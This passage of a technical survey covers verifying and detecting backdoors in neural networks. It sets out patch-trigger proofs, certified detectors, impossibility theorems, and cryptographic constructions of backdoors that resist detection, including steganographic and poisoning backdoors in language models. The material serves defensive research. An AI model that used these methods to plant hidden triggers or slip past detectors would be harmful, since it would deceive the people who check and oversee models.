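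### Bounding the network over every patch

The inner step uses abstract interpretation, which calculates what a program could do over a whole range of inputs without running it on each one. For a 3-by-3 patch on a 28-by-28 image, the method keeps the other 775 pixels fixed and lets each of the nine patch pixels take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It then calculates bounds on every neuron, layer by layer. If the upper bound on the target label's logit is below the lower bound on another label's logit, no patch at that position can produce the target label on that image.

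The bounds can be wider than necessary, but they must never be too narrow, or the proof would be wrong. Suppose the patch is a single pixel x, and two neurons have the activations

a = max(0, x − 0.4) and b = max(0, 0.6 − x).

The target label's logit is a + b, and the only other label has a logit of 0.8. Neurons a and b each range from 0 to 0.6, so adding their separate limits gives an upper bound of 1.2, which is above 0.8 and doesn't rule out the target label. But a is large only when x is large, and b only when x is small. Pham and Sun use a form of abstract interpretation called DeepPoly, which preserves some of this information by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Here the lines give a ≤ 0.6x and b ≤ 0.6(1 − x), so a + b is at most 0.6 and the network never predicts the target label.

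The same patch must also work on all K images in a set. Suppose one image gets the target label only if a certain patch pixel is above 0.7, and another only if that pixel is below 0.3. No single patch works on both images, even though each has a patch that works. The program combines the conditions for all K images and uses a constraint solver to check whether any patch could satisfy them together. It repeats this for each of the 676 patch positions.

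If the solver rules out every position, the set is safe. If it finds a possible patch, the program tries the patch on the real network, because the patch may satisfy only the widened bounds. If the patch fails, the program searches for a working one by optimisation. A patch that works on all K images makes the set unsafe. If the program can neither find a working patch nor rule one out, the result is "unknown".

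### From sets of images to a success rate

If a patch reaches θ, it works on a whole random set with a probability of at least θᴷ, so at most 1 − θᴷ of random sets can be safe. This limit is 41% for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. If the true share of safe sets is above this limit, no patch reaches θ. Unknown results can't produce a false proof, because they only lower the share of sets that the program proves safe.

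The choice of K is a compromise. A single image usually has some patch that works on it, so with K = 1 the program would rarely prove a set safe. With K = 100, most sets would be safe, but each would give almost no evidence. A patch with a 90% success rate would work on all 100 images only 0.003% of the time, so the tester would need more than 170,000 safe sets in a row to rule out such a patch with 99% confidence.

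### Why the test takes 95 rounds

Pham and Sun decide when to stop with a sequential probability ratio test, which weighs the evidence after every set. It compares two possible values for the share of safe sets, one slightly above the limit and one slightly below:

p₀ = (1 − θᴷ) + δ and p₁ = (1 − θᴷ) − δ.

If z of the first n sets are safe, the ratio

R = (p₁/p₀)ᶻ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ

measures how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does. The program concludes that no patch reaches θ once R falls to β/(1 − α), and gives up once R rises to (1 − β)/α. The setting β limits the chance of wrongly ruling out a patch, and α limits the chance of giving up when the share of safe sets is high enough. The program also stops if it finds a patch whose success rate on the whole test set reaches θ.

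With θ = 0.9, K = 5 and α, β and δ all at 0.01, p₀ is 0.4195 and p₁ is 0.3995. Each safe set multiplies R by 0.3995/0.4195, or 0.952, and the test stops when R is at most 0.0101. If every set is safe, the number of sets required is

n = ln(0.0101)/ln(0.952), or about 94.1,

using unrounded values, which means 95 sets. Pham and Sun report exactly 95 rounds for the label "0" in one digit classifier. Each set that the program can't prove safe raises R by about 3% and delays the conclusion. The label "2" took 188 rounds, which corresponds to 133 safe sets and 55 others.

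At θ = 0.8, p₀ is 0.6823 and p₁ is 0.6623, so each safe set multiplies R by only 0.971 and the test needs at least 155 sets. Weaker patches take longer to rule out because they work on a whole set less often.

The 1% limit on wrong conclusions applies only when the true share of safe sets is p₁ or less. For θ = 0.9, this covers patches with success rates of at least 90.3%, so the limit does not formally apply to a patch at exactly 90%. But if such a patch existed, the probability of 95 safe sets in a row would be about 10⁻³⁷, far below the 1% limit.

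The test takes so many rounds because, with this δ, it has to distinguish 42% from 40%. A tester could instead decide in advance to check six sets and rule out a patch only if all six are safe. This would wrongly rule out a patch at most 0.41⁶, or 0.5%, of the time. At θ = 0.8, checking twelve sets would keep the error rate below 1%.

### Results on digit classifiers

Pham and Sun tested 51 handwritten-digit classifiers trained on clean data. Of these, 45 had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The other six came from earlier verification research and included three convolutional networks and one with 1,024 neurons per layer.

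They first ran the inner step alone, on the first 100 test images with 3-by-3 patches. Ten target labels per network gave 510 tasks, and the program proved the set safe in 455 of them (89%), including every task for the six larger networks. In the other 55, the search may have missed a working patch or the bounds may have been too wide. A safe result here shows only that no patch works on all 100 images, so a patch could still work on 99 of them.

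The full method was much slower. The team ran it on six of the small networks with two values each for K and θ, which made 240 tasks. The time limit per task was two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. The table gives the average minutes per label, and its column headings include the smallest number of sets that could rule out a patch.

| Network | K = 5, θ = 0.9 (95 sets) | K = 10, θ = 0.9 (150 sets) | K = 5, θ = 0.8 (155 sets) | K = 10, θ = 0.8 (206 sets) |
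|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | 32 | 47 | 56 | 69 |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | 342 | 494 | 552 | 600 |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 | 47 | 59 | 93 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | 477 | 588 | 600 | 600 |
| Tanh, 3 layers of 10 | 114 | 105 | 51 | 26 |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The networks use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation functions. The method worked best with K = 5 and θ = 0.9, ruling out patches for all ten labels in three networks and for nine labels in the larger sigmoid network. Seven of the average times equal the ten-hour limit, so all 70 tasks they cover must have timed out, including every task for the larger tanh network. DeepPoly's bounds are probably less precise for tanh.

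In the smaller tanh network, which is clean, the program found working triggers for "2" and "5" at θ = 0.8, so no verifier could have proved that none exists for those labels. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that leading image classifiers are also highly vulnerable to universal perturbations.

To test the trigger search, Pham and Sun trained another 45 networks after stamping a white 3-by-3 square on 20% of the training images. The program found a trigger in 33 of them (73%), taking 50 seconds on average, and each trigger was exactly the white square. The search never started on the other 12. Some of these networks gave every image the target label, which left no images to test, and in the rest the planted square worked less than 80% of the time.

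The search therefore succeeded on every network the team tried it on, but under favourable conditions. The team had used the planted square to select images on which the square worked, which a tester could not do. The experiment also did not measure how often the full method would wrongly declare a backdoored network safe.

### What the proof covers

A proof for 3-by-3 patches does not apply to a 4-by-4 patch or a faint overlay. Pham and Sun explain that a tester can handle a trigger of another shape by using a square large enough to contain it, but this widens the bounds and makes an "unknown" result more likely. The method can also handle blended patches if the tester knows the blending strength, and backdoors that affect one source class if the tester draws images only from that class. Triggers that cover the whole image would probably make the result inconclusive, and reflections are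 hard to express as constraints.

The computation grows quickly with the size of the image and the network. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 49,284 positions for a 3-by-3 patch, 73 times as many as a digit image. The time needed to calculate the bounds grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer.

The proof also depends on where the images come from. Pham and Sun drew their sets from 10,000 test images. A tester with 100 clean images could draw millions of different sets of five, but the sets would overlap, and the conclusion would apply only to those 100 images.

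To reach a conclusion about new inputs, the tester must draw the images at random from D and use each one only once. The 95-round test would then need 475 images, but the six-set version would need only 30 for a given target label. If the tester used the same sets for all ten labels, the chance of any wrong conclusion would be at most about 5%. However, the six-set version is easy to fail. For a label such as "2", where 29% of the sets were not proved safe, all six would be proved safe only about 13% of the time.

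Thirty images are far fewer than the 3,000 that the union bound required for measuring every patch. The tester needs only enough images to judge one patch, the one that works best on future inputs. That patch does not depend on which images the tester draws, and a proof that covers every patch must cover it.

### Verifying against universal perturbations

Other proofs cover triggers that add the same small change to every image. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) defines the worst case as the largest fraction γ of inputs whose label a single permitted perturbation can change. Since a successful trigger changes labels, a limit on γ also limits the attack success rate. If a fraction s of the inputs do not already receive the target label, the success rate is at most γ/s. With ten equally common labels, s is 90%, so a γ of 15% limits the success rate to 16.7%.

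Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, calculate a related limit for a trained network. For each image, they find a lower bound, linear in the perturbation, on the correct label's margin over each of the other labels. A solver then looks for the perturbation that leaves the fewest images provably correct. The certified accuracy is the share of the sample that remains provably correct under that perturbation.

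To extend the result from n random images to all inputs with confidence 1 − ξ, they subtract a margin t that solves

(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ).

At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. For one digit classifier, a sample of 1,000 images was enough to show that accuracy would stay above 84.73% under any single perturbation that changed each pixel by at most 6/255 of its range.

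A white patch on a black background changes pixels by the full range. When Zeng and colleagues allowed changes that large, the certified accuracies of clean and backdoored networks did not differ. But when the planted trigger was an overlay of strength 5/255, the backdoored network's certified accuracy dropped sharply before the permitted change reached that strength, while a clean network's did not.

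Certified accuracy also drops as networks get larger, because the bounds widen from layer to layer. The largest digit classifier in the study had a certified accuracy of 45% at a limit of 4/255, 9% at 6/255 and zero at 8/255. A low figure doesn't mean a harmful perturbation exists. In another test, certified accuracy was 0.33%, but the best of three attacks reduced the network's accuracy by only 0.41 percentage points.

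*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) tightens the bounds by choosing them jointly for several images. Suppose two images share a perturbation d, a single number between −0.1 and 0.1, and their margins are at least 0.1 + 3d and 0.1 − 3d. Either bound can fall to −0.2, so neither bound alone proves that its image stays correctly classified. But the average of the two bounds is always 0.1, so at least one image stays correctly classified for every d.

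In general, suppose image i has a margin of at least aᵢ + Lᵢ·d, where d is now a list of pixel changes of at most ε each. The method looks for weights λᵢ that add up to 1 and make

Σ λᵢaᵢ − ε·‖Σ λᵢLᵢ‖₁

as large as possible. The second term is the most that any permitted perturbation can subtract from the weighted average, so if the result is zero or more, no perturbation can make the network misclassify every image in the group. At the same time, the method adjusts the slopes of the bounds to suit the whole group. This raised certified accuracy from 75% to 89% for one digit classifier trained to be robust. Verifying a group of 10 or 20 images took at most 12 seconds on average, even for the larger convolutional networks.

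Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, add branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases according to whether a chosen ReLU neuron's input is negative or positive. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so its bounds no longer need to be loose. With 50 images and a 50-minute time limit, the method improved on the best existing verifier by up to 4.8 percentage points. It certified 65.4% accuracy for an ordinarily trained classifier of small photographs at a perturbation limit of 1/255. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that neither their verifier nor any other deterministic one scales to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet.

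More recent work is also limited in scale. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new way to divide such problems on 817 cases involving aircraft collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. They wanted to prove that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs, which differs from proving that no trigger exists. They describe verification across several runs of a network as "much underexplored".

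These proofs cover only triggers that are small, fixed changes, which excludes, for example, the semantic triggers in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. The same paper points out that some small changes should alter the label, such as adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1.

### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) proves that its detector will flag any network with a trigger that meets certain conditions. This is different from proving that a network has no working trigger.

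CBD takes one correctly classified clean image from each class and adds random Gaussian noise to 1,024 copies of each image. For each class, it records the share of copies that the network gives each label, then averages each label's share over the classes. The highest average is the local dominant probability. In a clean digit classifier, this probability should be near 10%, because most copies keep their original label. Suppose a backdoor causes 30% of the copies of each other digit to be labeled "7", and all the copies of the 7 keep their label. The average for "7" is (9 × 30% + 100%)/10, or 37%.

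A backdoored network can give the target label to noisy copies of a clean image even without the trigger. A robust trigger still works when noise is added, so the network must give the target label to a large region around each triggered image. If the trigger changes the image only slightly, that region also includes many noisy copies of the clean image.

To choose a cut-off, the team trains up to 100 clean "shadow" networks of the same architecture on the tester's clean data. With 100 of them, the detector uses conformal prediction to flag the suspect if its score is higher than at least 95 of theirs, a 5% significance level. Some shadow networks score very high because they have had so little training, so the detector can discard some of the highest scores. If it discards 20, the suspect only has to exceed 76 of the original 100.

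The guarantee depends on how far the trigger moves an image and how well it withstands noise. Let Δ be the largest distance between any of the sampled images and its triggered version, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Let π be the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that receive the target label, for whichever sampled image has the lowest share. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the share around the clean image must be at least

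Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this exceeds the cut-off c, so does the average for the target label, and the detector flags the network. Detection is therefore certain if

Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(c)).

With σ = 1, c = 0.3 and π = 0.9, the guarantee covers triggers with Δ below 1.81. A 3-by-3 white square on a black background changes nine pixels by 1 each, so its Δ is √9 = 3. The guarantee would not cover it even if π were 0.99.

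Xiang and colleagues first tested random faint patterns with a Δ of at most 0.75 and a success rate of at least 90%. The guarantee covered up to 98% of the attacks on traffic-sign classifiers, 84% on house numbers, 98% on small photographs and 40% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The detector caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of the attacks, respectively. The gap between guaranteed and actual detection was larger for more familiar triggers. In the following table, the detector discarded the highest 20% of shadow scores, and the share of attacks covered by the guarantee is in brackets.

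| Classifier | Patch | Chessboard | Blended pattern | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) | 0% |
| House numbers | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) | 0% |
| Small photographs | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) | 25% |

The guarantee covers few of the patches on traffic signs because they change the image too much. The 25% false positive rate is close to what the theory allows. If the detector discards a share b of the shadow scores and uses significance level α, the upper limit on the false positive rate approaches

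α + (1 − α)·b

as the number of shadow networks grows. For α = 5% and b = 20%, this is 24%. The limit assumes that shadow networks tend to have higher scores than properly trained clean ones, which was true in the team's tests. When the detector discarded no scores, it had no false positives, but detected only 50% of the patches and 45% of the blended patterns on small photographs.

CBD also needs a fairly large clean dataset. The main experiments used 5,000 images to train the shadow networks, or 10,000 for the ImageNet task. With 100 images per class, the detector caught only 35% of the patches on small photographs and guaranteed detection for none of them. Discarding 40% of the shadow scores raised the share caught to 60% and the share guaranteed to 10%.

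If CBD passes a network, the tester can rule out triggers that meet the condition, but not larger or less robust ones. A trigger can have a high attack success rate without meeting the condition. For example, one that works on 95% of inputs may fail on one of the sampled images, which would make π close to zero, and the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover image warps. Xiang and colleagues trained networks with successful warping backdoors that CBD could neither detect nor certify. Adding noise to each input many times and taking the majority label quickly reduced the success rate of these backdoors, but this is a defence for a network already in use.

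## Limits that hold for every detector

Each detector described so far works on some backdoors and fails on others. Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector can work on all backdoors if nothing restricts the attacker or the data. Cryptographers have also described specific backdoors and proved that no detector can find them in a reasonable time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most researchers believe.

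### Detecting poisoned training data

Pichler and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether an attacker poisoned a network's training data. Someone trains the network on N examples. With probability one half, all the examples come from a clean distribution P₀. Otherwise, an attacker has replaced a share γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b. The detector receives the trained network and M extra clean examples, and must decide which case occurred. Its error α is the probability of a wrong answer, so random guessing gives an error of 50%.

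Nobody could do this if P_b were the same as P₀, so the theorem requires the total variation distance between them to be at least 1 − β, where β is small. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

The proof compares four types of detector, each with more information than the one before.

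| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained network and M clean examples |
| 1 | The whole training set and M clean examples |
| 2 | The whole training set and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| 3 | The whole training set, P₀ and the attacker's distribution P_b |

A detector with more information can do at least as well as one with less. For example, someone with the training set can train a network on it and run any Type 0 detector on the result. A limit on Type 2 detectors therefore also applies to a tester who has only the network and some clean data.

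Let K be the number of different examples that could possibly occur. For a Type 2 detector to have an error of at most α against every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b, the training set must satisfy

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) ).

If K is infinite, no training set is large enough, and for every detector there is an attack against which it does no better than guessing.

Suppose α is 10% and β is 0.001. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, K is about 2.2 million and the bound is about 60 training examples, fewer than the 150 in the dataset. For 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, K is 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and the bound is about 10⁹⁴² images, far more than the 60,000 in the usual training set.

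The bound grows roughly with the square root of K, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. In the proof, clean examples are equally likely to be any of K possibilities. The attacker secretly picks βK of these at random and draws poisoned examples only from them. A detector can then detect the poisoning only if the same example appears more than once. If the attacker picks a million possibilities and the training set has 100 examples, the chance of a repeat is at most 0.5%, so the detector's error is at least 49.75%. This holds even if the attacker replaces the entire training set.

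### Why extra clean data does not help

The bound does not depend on M, the number of extra clean examples. It applies even to a Type 2 detector, which knows the clean distribution exactly. Knowing the distribution is as good as having unlimited clean data.

It lacks information about the attack. A Type 3 detector, which knows P_b, can look for examples that are common under P_b and rare under P₀. With 10% of the examples poisoned and β at 0.001, it needs only about 100 training examples to reduce its error to about 0.1%, however large K is.

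The theorem thus means that every detector has some attack that defeats it, but different detectors may require different attacks. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that projects two-dimensional data onto a line and checks whether the projections look normal. An attacker who knows the line can shift the poisoned examples without changing the distribution of their projections. In a test with 150 training examples and a poisoning rate of 50%, the check gave a p-value of 0.24, so it missed an attack that had moved the classifier's decision boundary.

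The proof allows arbitrary data and attackers, but real ones are more constrained. If all possible examples were equally likely, a digit dataset would consist of random noise with random labels, and no classifier could learn anything from it. The attacker in the proof is also unusual, since the poisoned examples need not share a trigger or a target label. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios but conclude, much as Khaddaj and colleagues did, that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attack. They also prove that if the possible distributions are restricted enough for a learning algorithm to recognise unfamiliar data, enough clean examples can make a Type 1 detector almost as good as a Type 3 detector. However, a Type 1 detector has the training set, which our tester lacks.

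The theorem has little bearing on the formal question of whether any trigger reaches the success rate θ. In the proof, poisoned training sets look almost exactly like clean ones when averaged over the attacker's secret choices. Networks trained on the two kinds of data must therefore look alike too, and working triggers must be about equally common in both groups. A detector could fail to tell whether a network was trained on poisoned data and still answer the formal question correctly every time.

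### Undetectable means indistinguishable

In the cryptographic results, the attack is public and defeats every efficient detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that later papers build on. A detector receives a network produced either by an honest training procedure or by the attacker's version of it, and must decide which. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector's distinguishing advantage, the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate, shrinks towards zero as the networks get larger. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Under black-box undetectability the detector can only run the network, while under white-box undetectability it also sees all the weights.

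The proofs start from a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They convert each instance of the problem into a network drawn from the backdoored distribution if the answer is "yes" and from the honest distribution if the answer is "no". Running a detector with a lasting advantage on these networks would solve the problem with the same advantage, so no such detector exists if the problem is hard.

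Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier that black-box testing cannot detect, assuming secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored network and the original give different answers is infeasible. This limit does not apply to a tester who can read the weights, because the signature check might be visible in the network.

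Their white-box results cover two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One uses Random Fourier Features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen wave functions and trains only the layer after them. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the tester sees the weights, the training data and those random numbers. A detector could be used to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of deciding whether noisy data hides a periodic pattern in an unknown direction, and therefore to solve lattice problems that underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The other result covers networks with random ReLU neurons and relies on the hardness of Sparse PCA, as does the attack by Choudhary and colleagues described below.

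These results also limit proofs of robustness. Suppose an honest training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone planted an undetectable backdoor in its output. A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored classifier. If the verifier were also efficient, it could certify almost none of the honest classifiers either, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish them from backdoored ones.

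Whether these backdoors count under the formal question depends on the trigger family T. The signature backdoor is non-replicable, meaning someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. Its trigger therefore cannot be a fixed patch or overlay, which anyone could copy. If T contains only fixed changes, the correct answer may be "no" even though the key holder can change the label of any input.

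According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key to the Random Fourier Features backdoor can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides. Honest networks must then be vulnerable to such examples too, because otherwise searching for them would detect the backdoor.

### Obfuscated networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove that backdoors can be undetectable even with white-box access in networks produced by any training method, as long as the honest supplier obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

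The theorem assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation. This strong form of obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A detector would have to break one of these tools. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, to extend the idea to language models.

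They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. They also compare backdoored networks only with honest networks that someone has obfuscated. A buyer who receives an ordinary readable network does not face this attack, and one who receives an obfuscated network can refuse it. As in the black-box result, the backdoor is non-replicable, so a family of fixed triggers would not include it.

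### Pre-trained image classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to image classifiers used in practice, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Their result requires the network to end in one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The attacker starts with a trained classifier and may change its weights freely.

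The proof relies on the Sparse PCA detection problem. Someone receives t points in d dimensions and has to decide between two cases. In one, the points come from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, N(0, I). In the other, they come from

N(0, I + s·vvᵀ),

which has some extra spread, s, along an unknown direction v. The direction is sparse, which means that only k of its d coordinates are not zero. With enough points, one could try every set of k coordinates and look for the extra spread. But if d is 512 and k is 22, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ sets to try.

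Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves the problem when k is at most about √d and s is small enough compared with k·√(log d / t). The main evidence is a link to the planted clique problem, which asks whether a random network contains a hidden group whose members are all connected to one another. Despite much effort, nobody has found an efficient algorithm for this when the group has fewer than about √n of the network's n members.

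Choudhary and colleagues show how to turn the points into a classifier. If the points have no extra spread, the classifier is distributed like a clean reference network, which is the original classifier with a little random noise added to some weights. If they do, it is distributed like a backdoored network. Any efficient detector with a lasting advantage would therefore solve Sparse PCA, even if it was designed with full knowledge of the attack except for its random choices.

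The team tested the attack on ten networks for each of nine combinations of dataset and architecture. The table gives the average attack success rate, followed in brackets by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 99.5% (6.1) | 93.5% (8.5) | 99.6% (0.2) |
| House numbers | 75.5% (5.9) | 80.4% (9.1) | 95.5% (1.4) |
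| Traffic signs | 75.0% (7.9) | 60.8% (7.0) | 70.8% (0.4) |

The trigger-inversion methods described earlier had average distinguishing advantages of 0.14 (Neural Cleanse), 0.01 (FeatureRE) and 0.21 (UNICORN) on these networks. FeatureRE usually flagged either every network or none, and Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged about a third of the clean reference networks.

The 0.12 figure is an average of absolute differences, so it also counts cases where a detector flagged clean networks more often than backdoored ones. Averaging the signed differences gives about 0.05. Most of that average comes from UNICORN, which flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored networks and 15 of the 90 clean ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few percent of the time.

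Clean accuracy separates some of these networks much better than the three detectors do. For house numbers, the clean ResNet-18 reference networks averaged 94.3% accuracy (standard deviation 0.3 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% (standard deviation 5.2 points). If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, flagging every network below 93% would catch about 93% of the backdoored networks and almost none of the clean ones. The theorem covers testers who know what accuracy to expect, though an ordinary tester may not.

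This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers become very wide. Choudhary and colleagues note that they cannot give the rate at which the advantage shrinks, because the planted clique conjecture does not specify one. The theorem therefore sets no maximum advantage for a network of any particular size.

### What counts as a clean network

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference network counts as clean because it gives nearly the same outputs as the original classifier, which they assume has no backdoor. This argument suits a definition of "clean" based on behaviour, but it is less convincing for someone asking whether a supplier tampered with the network, because honest suppliers don't normally add noise to finished weights. A detector that looked for such noise would flag the backdoored networks and the reference networks equally often, as the theorem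 requires, but it might rarely flag a network trained in the ordinary way. A tester with a trusted copy of the original could also see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change included a backdoor.

The planted trigger adds the same faint pattern to every image and changes each pixel by at most 24/255 of its range, so it could easily belong to T. If no trigger in T reached θ on the reference networks, answering the formal question would mean solving Sparse PCA. The proof does not establish that condition, because it assumes that the original classifier is clean. Ordinary classifiers are often vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, and 24/255 is a generous limit. If both kinds of network have working triggers, the correct answer is "yes" for both, and a search might find those triggers easily.

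Choudhary and colleagues tried each planted trigger on the matching clean reference network. The triggers usually had little effect, but their average success rate was 29.0% for one group of house-number classifiers. For Vision Transformers trained on small photographs, it was 18.8%, with a standard deviation of 35.7 points. A spread that large across ten networks means a trigger worked more than half the time on at least one clean network.

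### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot detect

The results so far do not rule out a successful detector with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026) rules one out for one class of networks. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that has normally distributed entries and compresses n numbers into m. The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, so that similar inputs to them give similar outputs and different inputs give different ones. The original inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

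The backdoor is a key that the holder can add to any input to get a different input with almost the same output. The paper calls such a pair a collision. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, including all their weights, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have, however much computation it uses. An efficient test gets close to this limit by checking whether the first layer's weights are slightly too small overall.

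Undetectability here does not depend on any unproven assumption. The paper uses the assumption that lattice problems are hard only to show that no one without the key can efficiently find collisions nearly as close as the key holder's. The key holder's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). If n is 100 times m, then √(m/n) is 0.1 and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰.

Honest and backdoored networks contain the same kinds of collision, so an unlimited search would find a close collision in either. The only difference is that the attacker knows one, and examining the weights cannot show what the attacker knows. According to the paper, an honest trainer could use the same key to prove who trained a network.

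A collision keeps the network's output almost the same, so it is not a backdoor under the formal question, which requires a trigger to change the label to the attacker's target. It can still do harm, for example by giving a dangerous input almost the same output as a harmless one. But even if the formal question covered collisions, the correct answer would usually be the same for honest and backdoored networks, so a detector would not be wrong to give the same answer for both.

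### What unlimited computing would settle

The following table compares the theorems.

| Result | Networks | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Two kinds with one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Continuous Learning With Errors or Sparse PCA is hard |
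| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained classifiers ending in fully connected layers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Random compressing first layer | All weights | None for undetectability |

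For a finite trigger family T, a tester with unlimited computing and enough clean images could answer the formal question by trying every trigger. As before, the tester would allow a gap below θ so that borderline cases don't matter. No cryptographic assumption can prevent this search, so the barrier is the amount of computing required. For 3-by-3 patches on digit images, the search would take about 10²⁸ runs of the network.

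A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values. If a faint overlay can change each value by at most 24/255, there are 49 possible changes per value and about 10⁵¹⁹² possible overlays. By the union bound, about 600,000 clean images would be enough to measure every overlay's success rate for one label to within 10 percentage points. A tester with a small clean dataset may therefore run short of images as well as computing power.

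### Relearning a poisoned backdoor

An attacker who can only poison data has less power than these theorems assume. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko considers an attacker whose secret rule decides which inputs are triggers and reaches the network only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Kaneko's theorem states that if training on m labelled examples teaches the network the rule, a defender with m such examples can learn it too.

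In the proof, the defender runs the attacker's training procedure on the defender's examples. The resulting network recognises triggers with the same error rates as the attacker's, so it is a working copy of the rule. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, training cannot install it in a network. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because information about the key can enter the network only through the labels.

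Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. In one version, the rule depended on a single number in a secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defenders' models classified 85% to 93% correctly. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. The attackers' models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples but only about 50% on new ones, and the defenders' models did no better. For three published text backdoors, which used sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, the attackers' and defenders' average accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

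The result does not help a tester who has only clean data. Every clean input is an example of "not a trigger", so the rule that nothing is a trigger fits them all. Kaneko says that the theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether one exists, and that white-box access does not by itself supply trigger examples.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with trigger inversion. The backdoor required up to ten strings to appear together. The search generated possible triggers, and the backdoored model's replies supplied the labels. The defender could learn rules with up to eight strings this way, using somewhat more examples than with perfect labels, but most runs with ten strings failed. The search used the attacker's intended reply, which a tester normally would not know.

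The theorem narrows down who could use a cryptographic backdoor. The attacker needs more than the ability to plant training examples, such as control over the network's weights or the random numbers used in training, so the likely attacker is a dishonest supplier rather than a stranger who plants examples on the open web. But a particular detector can still miss a backdoor created by ordinary poisoning.

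### Detecting the trigger at run time

Because some backdoors are undetectable in advance, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. In its game, the attacker first chooses an input distribution and an honest function f that labels each input 0 or 1. A random input x* then becomes the trigger. The attacker must choose a backdoored function f* that labels x* differently from f but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

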